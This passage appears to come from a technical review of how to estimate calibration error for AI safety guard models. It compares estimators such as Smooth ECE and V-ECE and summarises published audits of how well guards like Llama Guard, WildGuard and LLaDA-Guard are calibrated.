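In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested 17 estimators, including Smooth ECE, on problems where the true ECE was known. They took the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data, fitted a calibration function to each, and drew new labels from that function. This let them compute the population ECE exactly, and its median was 0.012. Most of the estimators that use the same data to fit a calibration curve and to measure its distance from the diagonal overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of draws. We would expect this from the noise floor. With evenly spread scores, the floor is 0.03 for the smallest test set (915 examples) and 0.014 for the largest (10,177 examples), so it is above the median population ECE at every test set size.

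The V-ECE estimator tends to be too low. It splits the test set into five parts and fits a recalibration function on four of them. For each example in the fifth part, it uses the function only to guess whether the true rate is above or below the classifier's score. With y as the label and f as the score, it counts y − f if the guess is "above" and f − y if the guess is "below", then averages over all examples. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the guesses are unrelated to the held-out labels, and the average differs from zero only by chance. A wrong guess about a miscalibrated score lowers the result, so the expected value never exceeds population ECE. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error.

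V-ECE was significantly more accurate than Smooth ECE in this test, and binned ECE with 15 bins of equal size was about as accurate as V-ECE. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Smooth ECE estimates a different quantity, which can be lower than population ECE. Still, it shows that Smooth ECE's theoretical advantages don't make it the best estimator of the average gap. Using both V-ECE and Smooth ECE is helpful for a guard model, because a V-ECE clearly above zero probably means the miscalibration is real, even when Smooth ECE is close to its noise floor.

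Neither estimator gives an upper limit on the error, which an operator needs for assurance that the error is small. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) derive upper bounds on population ECE that hold with a chosen probability for any finite sample. One bound assumes that the calibration function's total up-and-down movement is limited. If higher scores always mean a higher rate of harm, that movement is at most 1. The other bound makes no assumption about the original classifier but requires adding a little random noise to its scores before using them, which makes the calibration function smooth. They report that the noise hardly affects classification performance. This resembles Smooth ECE, except that the noise is added to the scores the operator actually uses.

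### Fixed or automatic bandwidth

The automatic bandwidth has the stronger guarantees, but it smooths two classifiers by different amounts. A fixed bandwidth, such as the 0.05 in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoids this.

For small test sets, the choice between a fixed bandwidth of 0.05 and an automatic one hardly affects well-calibrated classifiers. With evenly spread scores, the noise floor is 0.05 at about 220 texts, so the automatic bandwidth would also be near 0.05. The choice matters more for large samples. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* used up to 10,000 questions per dataset, and at 10,000 the noise floor is about 0.007 with the fixed bandwidth and 0.014 with the automatic one. A fixed bandwidth is therefore better for detecting small, consistent errors in a large sample, but worse for detecting errors that change direction over a short range of scores,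 because these cancel out however much data there is.

A reasonable practice is to report the automatic value as the main result and the value at 0.05 for comparison with other work, each with the number of texts and its noise floor.

### Scores near 0 and 1

Guard models often give most texts a score very close to 0 or 1, so rounding can destroy information. Software that stores scores with few digits may turn 0.9997 into 1, and the logit-scale version of Smooth ECE can't use a score of exactly 1. Saving the difference between the two label logits avoids this problem.

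The labels are also less informative at the extremes. Suppose 1,000 texts each score 0.001. If the classifier is calibrated, an average of one will be harmful, and there is a 37% chance that none will be. Even if the true rate is 0.003, three times the score, there is a 5% chance of finding none. A test set of this size is too small to confirm that such low scores are accurate, and the logit-scale version doesn't help because it doesn't add any data.

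Few texts score in the middle of the range, where many operators set their thresholds. The overall smECE can be 0.01 even when the error is 0.3 on the 3% of texts with middling scores. The grey band in the diagram is wide at these scores. The remedy is to label more of these texts and then reweight the sample, as described below.

### Scores with only a few values

Some classifiers can output only a few scores, such as confidence in multiples of 10%. Błasiok and Nakkiran say that using a separate bin for each value is reasonable in this case. All the texts in a bin then have the same score, so overconfidence at one score can't cancel underconfidence at another, and the estimate doesn't depend on where bin boundaries are placed. Their example is 346 daily rain forecasts for the Finnish city of Tampere, all in multiples of 10%.

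Unlike using one bin per score, smoothing can combine errors at different scores. Suppose half of all texts score 0.4 and 50% of these are harmful, while the other half score 0.5 and 40% of these are harmful. The classifier's scores are 0.1 too low for the first half and 0.1 too high for the second. One bin per score gives an ECE of 0.10, but smECE is about 0.06 because the two errors partly cancel.

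Scores based on repeated sampling are an intermediate case. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* sampled 50 answers to each question and used the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence, so the possible values were 0.02 apart. Smoothing at 0.05 is sensible with gaps this small. However, the score is noisy. If a guard model has a 50% chance of answering "unsafe", the share of "unsafe" answers in 50 attempts typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.07.

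smECE can be almost zero for a classifier that gives every input the same score and so conveys no information. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) replaced every confidence of an image classifier with one constant, its accuracy on 10,000 calibration images. On 40,000 test images, this lowered the smECE from 9.44% to 0.18% but worsened the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275. They recommend always reporting a measure such as the Brier score or cross-entropy alongside the calibration error. The unmodified classifier's binned ECE was 9.42%, so with this much data the two estimators agreed almost exactly.

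### Label errors

More data reduces chance variation but doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose annotators mislabel a fraction r of the texts at random, equally often in both directions. The observed rate of harm for a perfectly calibrated classifier is then not f but

$$f + r(1 - 2f)$$

When a fraction r of the labels are wrong, the observed rate of positives is too high at low scores and too low at high scores, so the classifier looks overconfident. If nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, the label errors add a spurious smECE of about r. With 3% of labels wrong, a perfect guard model would get an smECE of about 0.03 on a test set of any size. If the scores were evenly spread, the spurious smECE would be about half that.

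Relabelling a random sample of the whole test set is safer than checking only the texts on which the classifier and the label disagree most. Checking only those texts corrects the label errors that count against the classifier and leaves those that agree with it, so the corrected estimate is biased in the classifier's favour. A random sample gives an estimate of the label error rate in each direction, and smECE can then be compared with the value those errors would produce on their own.

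### Test sets sampled by class

Many safety test sets contain roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, although harm is rare in live traffic. smECE computed on such a set describes calibration at the test set's prevalence. To estimate calibration on live traffic, weight the texts so that each class counts as much as it does there. If a fraction ρ of the test set and a fraction π of the traffic is harmful, the weights are

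$$w_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{\pi}{\rho}, \qquad w_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{1-\pi}{1-\rho}$$

To weight the texts, an evaluator multiplies each residual in step 2 of the algorithm by its text's weight and divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. The *relplot* functions take only scores and labels, so the evaluator has to write this step separately.

Suppose half of a test set is harmful, compared with 2% of live traffic. To match live traffic, each harmful text gets a weight of 0.04 and each harmless one 1.96. If 100 test texts score 0.8 and 80 of them are harmful, the classifier is calibrated on the test set at that score. After weighting, the harmful texts count as 3.2 and the harmless ones as 39.2, so the estimated rate of harm in live traffic at that score is 7.5%. Weighting measures this miscalibration, but correcting the scores for the new prevalence is a separate step.

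The noise-floor check also changes. In a test set with extra harmful texts, the label of a text scored f is no longer harmful with probability f, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated on live traffic. The evaluator should redraw labels with the probability

$$\frac{f/w_{\text{harmful}}}{f/w_{\text{harmful}} + (1-f)/w_{\text{harmless}}}$$

and then give each text the weight for its new label. For a text scored 0.02 in the example, this probability is 0.5. Bootstrap resamples should keep the number of texts in each class fixed, as the original sampling did.

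Class weights are valid only if the harmful texts in the test set resemble the harmful texts in live traffic, and likewise for the harmless ones. A benchmark of deliberate jailbreak attempts fails this condition if most harmful requests from real users are direct. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of text missing from the test set.

Sampling live traffic by score avoids the problem. An operator could label every flagged text and a random 1% of the rest, and weight each text by the inverse of its chance of selection. The resulting estimates have high variance. If the operator labels 1,000 of 100,000 unflagged texts and finds two harmful ones, the estimate is 200 missed harmful texts, with a 95% interval from about 24 to 720. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold narrows this interval if most of the missed harmful texts have scores in that range.

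## How well calibrated guard models are

Most guard models are poorly calibrated in published tests. Their average binned ECEs are roughly 10% to 30% on standard benchmarks and much higher on unfamiliar kinds of text. Except where noted, the ECE figures below are binned and compare confidence with accuracy.

### An audit of nine guard models

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models released that year or the year before. Seven of their datasets contain prompts, four contain chatbots' answers, and a twelfth contains jailbreak prompts with the answers chatbots gave to them. The table gives each guard's average ECE over the first eleven datasets, with its lowest and highest ECE on a single dataset in brackets. Three of the guards judge only answers.

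| Guard model | ECE on prompts | ECE on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% (9.0–68.1) | 22.7% (14.2–29.1) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% (12.2–34.7) | 23.2% (12.8–29.9) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% (7.6–33.4) | 24.0% (11.1–32.3) |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% (8.0–50.5) | 26.1% (18.1–30.9) |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% (8.2–59.4) | 19.4% (15.2–25.6) |
| WildGuard | 14.4% (4.4–33.8) | 18.8% (12.8–23.3) |
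| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0% (15.1–52.5) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8% (13.1–25.6) |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4% (7.7–17.7) |

The ranges are so wide that a guard model's average is a poor guide to its calibration on any one kind of text. Some of the spread on prompts comes from the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts.

Liu and colleagues mainly found that guard models are overconfident. On one large set of prompts, most verdicts by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. If a guard were certain of every verdict, its ECE would equal its error rate. The two were close for Llama Guard on the BeaverTails dataset, where it missed 46.2% of the harmful answers and flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, so about 29% of its verdicts were wrong, and its ECE was 29.1%.

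These errors were mostly misses. Excluding datasets with only harmful examples, the three Llama Guard versions had a higher miss rate than false-positive rate in 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. A low harm probability from one of these models is therefore probably too low.

Other classifiers overestimate the probability of harm. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a toxicity classifier without training it on labelled comments, and compared its harm probabilities with the share of human raters who called each of 142,658 comments toxic. Their ECE was 0.25. When the classifier gave a comment a 0.97 probability of toxicity, on average only 49% of raters called it toxic.

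Not all guard models are overconfident, either. Liu and colleagues note in their appendix that MD-Judge and both Aegis guards are exceptions, although the Aegis guards' average ECEs are between 19% and 26%.

### Jailbreak prompts

On the jailbreak dataset, ECE ranged from 34.9% (WildGuard) to 69.3% (Llama Guard) for prompts and from 12.1% to 30.8% for the answers to those prompts. Disguising the requests seems to cause the poor calibration on prompts. On undisguised harmful requests from the same benchmark, HarmBench, WildGuard had an ECE of 6.3% and Llama Guard 3 had 8.8%, compared with 34.9% and 46.2% on the jailbreaks. Length doesn't explain the difference, since Llama Guard 3 had a lower ECE on the longest jailbreaks (33.4%) than on the shortest (49.6%).

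Liu and colleagues point out that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts despite its ECE of 34.9%. Most of this calibration error seems to come from underconfidence rather than overconfidence. If all the prompts are harmful, as the design of the dataset implies, precision is 100% and an F1 of 92.8% means that WildGuard flagged about 87% of them and misclassified the other 13%. In a bin where confidence exceeds accuracy, the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong verdicts, so overconfidence can contribute at most 13 points to the ECE. The other 22 points or so must come from underconfidence, which means that WildGuard flagged many jailbreaks correctly but with only modest confidence. This wouldn't affect an operator with a threshold of 0.5, but one who blocks only above 0.9 could let many of them through.

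Liu and colleagues also grouped the answers by the chatbot that wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 to 49.4% on answers from Solar, a spread of 39 points. The other guards had smaller spreads, from 12 points for MD-Judge to 34 for Llama Guard 2. They suggest that guards trained on one chatbot's answers generalise badly to those of other chatbots.

Each subset has only 33 to 69 answers, however. With 50 answers and evenly spread confidences, even a perfectly calibrated guard would have a binned ECE of about 12%. Aegis-Guard-Permissive had an ECE of 12.1% on the whole set, but its average over the ten subsets was 27.6%. Part of that increase may be real, because overconfidence on one chatbot's answers can cancel underconfidence on another's when the answers fall in the same bin. Noise alone can't explain the difference between 10.5% and 49.4%, but it could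 explain most of the smaller differences between chatbots.

Almost every guard model had an ECE at or near zero when classifying answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2. The attacks had mostly failed on these chatbots, and plain refusals are easy to classify.

### Blank and one-word prompts

Liu and colleagues looked for built-in bias by giving the guard models a prompt containing only a single space, and then one containing only the word "unsafe".

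| Guard model | Probability of "safe", blank prompt | Probability of "safe", the word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |

They interpret both columns as evidence of bias, but a blank prompt is harmless, so WildGuard's 99.5% is correct and the Aegis-Guard-Defensive score is the odd one. The second column is more worrying because the word "unsafe" on its own is not a harmful request, yet it lowered Llama Guard's probability of "safe" by 57 points. This suggests that single words can influence a score far too much.

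### LLaDA-Guard

The guards in the audit learn to predict a verdict token. LLaDA-Guard, the 2026 model by Lek and colleagues, instead scores how well each label explains the text. It is a masked diffusion language model, which fills in gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. To judge a prompt, it works as follows:

1. Hide a random 15% of the prompt's tokens.
2. Put the label "unsafe" in view and record the log-probability the model gives to each hidden token.
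3. Do the same with the label "safe".
4. Repeat with other random selections, three in total. For each label, average the results and scale them up to the length of the whole prompt.
5. Subtract the "safe" total from the "unsafe" total and pass the difference through a sigmoid.

If the totals are −212 with "unsafe" and −214 with "safe", the difference is 2 and the harm probability is 0.88. To judge an answer, the model hides only tokens in the answer and keeps the user's message visible. Lek and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 40,000 examples to give each text a higher likelihood under its correct label. The method takes six scoring passes, compared with one for a verdict-token guard.

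The paper compares LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guards on seven benchmarks. One, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", so any guard that gives low scores does well on it. The table shows selected guards and adds averages without PHTest, calculated from the paper's figures for each dataset.

| Guard model | ECE, seven benchmarks | ECE without PHTest | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
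|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 7.7% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 9.8% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 8.8% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8% | 8.9% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 13.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 12.2% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 19.2% | 0.207 | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard has the best average on every measure. The paper's summary compares its average ECE of 0.0875 with Qwen3Guard's 0.1384, which makes its advantage over ordinary verdict-token guards look larger than it is, because one of them, Llama Guard 3, averages 0.0951. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks. Its average is low because it did not do badly on any of them, with a worst ECE of 0.160 compared with 0.266 for Llama Guard 3.

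Some newer guards are worse calibrated than older ones. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, both from 2025, have a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, both from 2024. Llama Guard 4 also has more than twice the cross-entropy of any other guard in the comparison, probably because it makes some errors with extreme confidence. Cross-entropy penalises a wrong verdict much more at a confidence of 99.9999% than at 99%, while the two affect ECE almost equally.

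Lek and colleagues also report an overconfident-error rate, the share of all texts that a guard misclassifies with a confidence above 90%. On their plot, LLaDA-Guard has both a low ECE and a low overconfident-error rate, while Qwen3Guard is substantially higher on both. The rate needs no bins and counts the errors that an operator is least likely to send for review. Even a perfectly calibrated guard has a rate of 5% if it gives every verdict 95% confidence, so the rate doesn't measure calibration alone. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), on safety classifiers whose input representations drift, uses a similar "silent failure rate", the share of a classifier's errors with a confidence of at least 80%. Because the denominators differ, a guard that is wrong on 10% of texts and highly confident in half of those errors has an overconfident-error rate of 5% and a silent failure rate of 50%.

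### Unfamiliar formats

Guards trained on prompts and answers now also have to judge agents, which are chatbots that use tools over many steps. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on three benchmarks for this newer task. ATBench contains records of agents' tool use. In PolicyGuardBench, the guard must decide whether an agent broke a policy supplied with the record. DynaBench supplies a different policy with each conversation.

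The researchers trained UniGuard from the smallest Qwen3Guard, whose ECE was between 2% and 9% on eight ordinary tests of prompts and answers. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and rewrote each in several formats, including a conversation and an agent's record. A contrastive term in the training pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats. A calibration term compares the model's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions, and penalises overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

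| Guard model | ATBench F1 / ECE | PolicyGuardBench F1 / ECE | DynaBench F1 / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 / 49.2% | 4.3 / 41.4% | 56.7 / 39.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3 / 38.9% | 59.5 / 32.3% | 13.2 / 41.3% |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 / 33.6% | 60.6 / 46.3% | 65.9 / 44.7% |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 / 7.9% | 64.8 / 10.0% | 74.9 / 5.9% |
| UniGuard, no calibration term | 66.0 / 26.4% | 66.8 / 38.1% | 74.8 / 25.4% |
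| UniGuard, no contrastive term | 42.6 / 10.6% | 37.6 / 8.9% | 64.4 / 5.7% |

Much of Qwen3Guard's error on the first two benchmarks comes from missing nearly all the harm. AgentDoG is designed for agents' records and has the highest F1 on ATBench, but its ECE there is still 33.6%, so poor accuracy doesn't explain all the error. In the last two rows, removing the calibration term hardly changes F1 but raises ECE by 18 to 28 points, while removing the contrastive term lowers F1 a great deal and leaves ECE about the same.

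UniGuard kept its base model's performance on the eight ordinary tests, and its average ECE changed by only 0.04 points. Better calibration also made its confidence more useful for deciding which cases to send to review. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold that let the guard decide at least 80% of development cases automatically, with the rest going to review. On the three new benchmarks, UniGuard still decided 73% to 78% of cases, while the version without the calibration term decided only 34% to 42%.

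### Training on paraphrases

A guard's score can change when an answer is merely reworded. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning*, a guard gives "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. The paper's training method needs no safety labels. A language model writes paraphrases of each answer, the guard scores them all, and training moves the scores towards a common target. If a few scores differ greatly from the rest, the target stays close to the rest.

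The table shows ECE on BeaverTails before and after this training, and the temperature that best corrects each model's scores. A best temperature above 1 means the scores are too extreme, and one below 1 means they are too close to 0.5. The researchers allowed temperatures up to 5.

| Guard model | ECE before | ECE after | Best temperature before | Best temperature after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.3% | 18.5% | 5.0 | 2.8 |
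| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6% | 18.3% | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7% | 8.9% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7% | 12.7% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.3% | 42.3% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.3% | 44.4% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The paper describes this as a fundamental connection between consistency and calibration. A simpler explanation, based on the temperatures, is that the training makes scores less extreme. This helps Llama Guard, whose scores were far too extreme, and harms Granite Guardian, whose scores were about right. Llama Guard's accuracy also rose by two to three points, which accounts for perhaps a third of its improvement. Averaged over the six models, ECE fell only from 27.3% to 24.2%.

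### Why different papers disagree

The same guard can have very different ECEs on the same benchmark in different papers:

| Guard model and benchmark | Liu and colleagues | Lek and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% | – |
| WildGuard, BeaverTails | 23.2% | 12.7% | – |
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% | – |
| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 32.3% | 26.6% | – |
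| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, OpenAI Moderation | – | 28.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, ToxicChat | – | 15.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, BeaverTails | – | 10.5% | 2.1% |

None of the papers explains these differences. The Qwen3Guard rows likely differ because of the model's middle label, "controversial". Lek and colleagues used the strict mode, which counts such texts as unsafe. Pham and colleagues say only that they mapped other labels to safe and unsafe, and their F1 for the model on OpenAI Moderation is also much higher, at 79 compared with 66. If they counted controversial texts as safe, that could explain most of the gap. The Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard rows may differ because of sampling, instruction wording, or truncation of long texts.

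A lower ECE in a newer paper therefore isn't evidence that guard models have improved. Only comparisons within a single paper are reasonably safe, and even these need error bars. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) is unusual in reporting them. On ATBench, a model fine-tuned for the task had an ECE of 0.059 (95% interval 0.044 to 0.105), and GPT-6-Luna had 0.230 (0.181 to 0.285). These two models clearly differ, but a gap of a few hundredths between two guards on a test of this size might not reflect a real difference.

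### Possible causes

Lek and colleagues attribute the problem to training guards to predict only a single verdict token. They argue that such a guard can rely on any shortcut that separates the two classes in its training data, because nothing forces it to account for the rest of the text.

There is good evidence that some guard models rely on shortcuts. In one test, which revealed prompts a tenth at a time, verdict-token guards often jumped to near-certainty at a single alarming phrase, such as "credit card details", while LLaDA-Guard's score rose more gradually. In another, each guard judged the same safe answer paired with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of answers flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. But it rose by less than half a point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which predict a verdict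 token just as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard do. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard have separate instructions for judging prompts and answers, so better instructions may remove this shortcut without a new training method.

The evidence that the verdict token causes miscalibration is weaker. In Lek and colleagues' comparison, the ECE of verdict-token guards ranges from 9.5% to 25.8%, a much wider spread than the gap between LLaDA-Guard and the best of them. The researchers also tested LLaDA-Guard's weights with a direct verdict, which lowered average AUPRC from 0.916 to 0.889, but they don't report ECE for that version, and the model had been fine-tuned for the other method. Averaging over several random masks may explain part of the calibration gain, since ECE on their validation data fell when they used more than one. UniGuard uses a classifier head instead of a verdict token, but its ECE on new formats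 was still 25% to 38% without the calibration term.

There is better evidence that a mismatch between training and test text causes miscalibration. Qwen3Guard's ECE rose from single digits on ordinary tests to 39% or more on new formats with no change to its weights, and disguising harmful requests as jailbreaks had a similar effect on WildGuard. The mismatch can't be the only cause, though, because WildGuard had an ECE of 19.7% on prompts from the test portion of its own dataset, where the mismatch should be small.

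Disagreement about what counts as harmful probably contributes too. If a guard's policy is stricter than a benchmark's, the guard will confidently flag texts that the benchmark labels harmless, which the ECE counts as overconfidence. This could be why WildGuard did much worse on OpenAI Moderation (33.8%) than on XSTest (5.0%) in the 2024 audit, although no study has relabelled the texts under WildGuard's policy to check.

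### Which findings would hold under Smooth ECE

Searches of preprints under the metric's various names found no study that reports Smooth ECE for a guard model, though they could have missed work published only on company websites. The only study of harm classification they found is the CalibFormer paper by Dhar and colleagues, which uses Smooth ECE to evaluate a general-purpose model's confidence in classifying toxic comments.

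Researchers use smooth ECE outside moderation. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports it next to ten-bin ECE, and *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) applies it to classifiers of optical pulse signals. Work on moderation has continued to use bins. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), for example, uses ten. The abbreviation "smECE" sometimes refers to a different metric. In the image-classifier paper by Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, the "smECE" column appears, from the formula in their appendix, to report the SECE of Wang and Golebiowski.

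Smooth ECE is never lower than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so large errors in one direction would remain under it. If a guard is right 71% of the time and at least 90% confident in every verdict, its smooth ECE is at least 0.19. The two metrics would also nearly agree for a guard with almost all its scores at 0 or 1, like the reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* The overconfidence of the early Llama Guards and UniGuard's large improvement on new formats would therefore probably remain under smooth ECE.

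Small differences in calibration are much less reliable. LLaDA-Guard and Llama Guard 3 differ by less than one point on average, and which one is better calibrated varies by dataset. On the 450 prompts of XSTest, even a perfectly calibrated guard with evenly spread confidences would have a smooth ECE of about 3%, close to the binned ECE of 3.3% that Lek and colleagues report for WildGuard. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that different versions of ECE can rank image classifiers differently, but that the classifiers' accuracies differed enough to show which was better. Accuracy may not separate the leading guard models as clearly, because their F1 scores are often within a point or two of each other.

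WildGuard's ECE of 34.9% on jailbreak prompts might shrink the most under smooth ECE. If its wrong verdicts, 13% of the total, had a confidence near 1 and its correct ones all had a confidence of 0.75, binned ECE would be 0.35, as in the audit. Smooth ECE would be only about 0.15, because the kernel would blend the overconfident verdicts with the underconfident ones. If an evaluator instead applied smooth ECE to the harm probability, the result would again be 0.35, because every prompt is harmful and every score is too low, so no errors would cancel.

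## Why ranking and calibration are separate properties

Ranking quality depends only on the order of a classifier's scores, while calibration depends on their values, so a guard model can be good at one and bad at the other. In Lek and colleagues' comparison of 13 guards, Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest average AUPRC (0.941, compared with 0.927 for LLaDA-Guard), but its binned ECE for confidence was about five percentage points higher than LLaDA-Guard's. ShieldGemma 2B is a more extreme case. On BeaverTails, it had an AUPRC of 0.87, where random guessing would get a little over 0.5, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.25. It mostly scored harmful answers above harmless ones, but only about one harmful answer in seven scored high enough to be flagged.

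### Changing one without the other

AUROC depends only on which text scores higher in each pair of one harmful and one harmless text, with a tie counted as half a win. Applying a strictly increasing function to every score, such as squaring, preserves the order within every pair, so AUROC doesn't change. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) sets out the algebra and notes that such a function can change the Brier score. It can also break calibration. If a calibrated classifier's scores are squared, texts that scored 0.5, half of which are harmful, now score 0.25.

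The function has to be strictly increasing to guarantee the same AUROC, because merging different scores creates ties, which can change it. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states that no non-decreasing adjustment can improve AUROC, but this is true only if tied pairs earn no credit. In the table of ten invented texts, B is harmless but outscores the harmful texts C and D. If tied pairs earn half credit, giving B, C and D a shared score of 2/3, and E, F and G a shared score of 1/3, raises AUROC from 0.79 to 0.875.

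A classifier that gives every text a score equal to the prevalence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls ranking and calibration "fully orthogonal". A classifier that scores every harmless text 0.8 and every harmful one 0.9 has an AUROC of 1, but if half the texts are harmful, its average score is 0.35 too high, so its Smooth ECE is at least 0.35. The paper's own example of perfect ranking with terrible calibration, the familiar case of scores just below and just above 0.5, is weaker because it has a high ECE but a low Smooth ECE.

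Ranking and calibration are not entirely separate. A perfectly calibrated classifier can't have an AUROC below 0.5, because texts with higher scores are harmful more often.

### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose a dataset has two equally common kinds of text, and 90% of texts of the first kind are harmful, compared with 10% of the second. The table compares four classifiers that can tell the two kinds apart but can't distinguish between texts of the same kind. Each ECE is the population value, calculated from the predicted probability of harm.

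| Scores for the two kinds | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.295 | 0.219 | 0.129 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.800 | 0.730 | 0.640 | 0.090 |

In the first two rows, the harmful text scores higher than the harmless one in 81% of pairs and ties in 18%, so AUROC is 0.90. But at a threshold of 0.5, the first classifier labels 90% of the texts correctly, while the second blocks everything and labels only half correctly. Smooth ECE equals ECE in the first three rows because none of these rows has calibration errors in opposite directions.

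The last two columns add up to the Brier score:

$$E\big[(f-y)^2\big] = E\big[(f-\mu(f))^2\big] + E\big[\mu(f)\,(1-\mu(f))\big]$$

The calibration part is the average squared gap between each score and the actual rate of harm at that score. The refinement loss is the uncertainty that remains once those rates are known. It is low when most texts have scores at which nearly all or almost none of the texts are harmful. *Calibeating* (2022) describes it as the lowest Brier score that relabelling the scores could achieve. In the second row, relabelling 0.99 as 0.9 and 0.6 as 0.1 would lower the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.090.

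The same split exists for every proper scoring rule, meaning a loss that is lowest on average when the forecaster states the true probability. For log loss (cross-entropy), *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) gives the calibration part as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual rate and the score, and the refinement loss as the average entropy of the actual rate. The first classifier in the table has a log loss of 0.325, all of it refinement loss. The second ranks texts just as well, but its log loss is 0.673, barely better than the constant guess's 0.693.

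ECE and Smooth ECE average absolute gaps, so neither is a term in the split of a score into calibration and refinement losses. Chidambaram and Ge prove that within a broad family of losses, only the squared version of ECE is such a term. An evaluator therefore can't subtract Smooth ECE from the Brier score to find the refinement loss.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) applies a three-part version of the split to solar flare forecasts. A forecast's Brier score equals the score of a constant forecast at the overall flare rate (0.211), plus a miscalibration term, minus a discrimination term. The discrimination term is the improvement over the constant forecast after recalibration.

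| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| SIDC | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| ASSA | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| MCSTAT | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

ASSA is almost as well calibrated as NOAA but discriminates worst of the four. MCSTAT discriminates about as well as SIDC but has the worst calibration. Log loss reverses the order of the last two forecasts. ASSA's log loss is infinite because at least once it gave an event a probability of 0 or 1 and was wrong.

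### How refinement loss differs from AUROC

*Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) describes refinement as related to AUROC, and Hebbalaguppe and colleagues go further and use an AUROC as their measure of refinement. (Theirs is for confidence, so it measures whether correct verdicts have higher confidence than wrong ones.) For a perfectly calibrated classifier on balanced data, the relation is simple. If d is the difference between the scores of two texts drawn at random, then

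$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac12 + E|d|, \qquad \text{refinement loss} = \tfrac14 - \tfrac12\,E\big[d^2\big]$$

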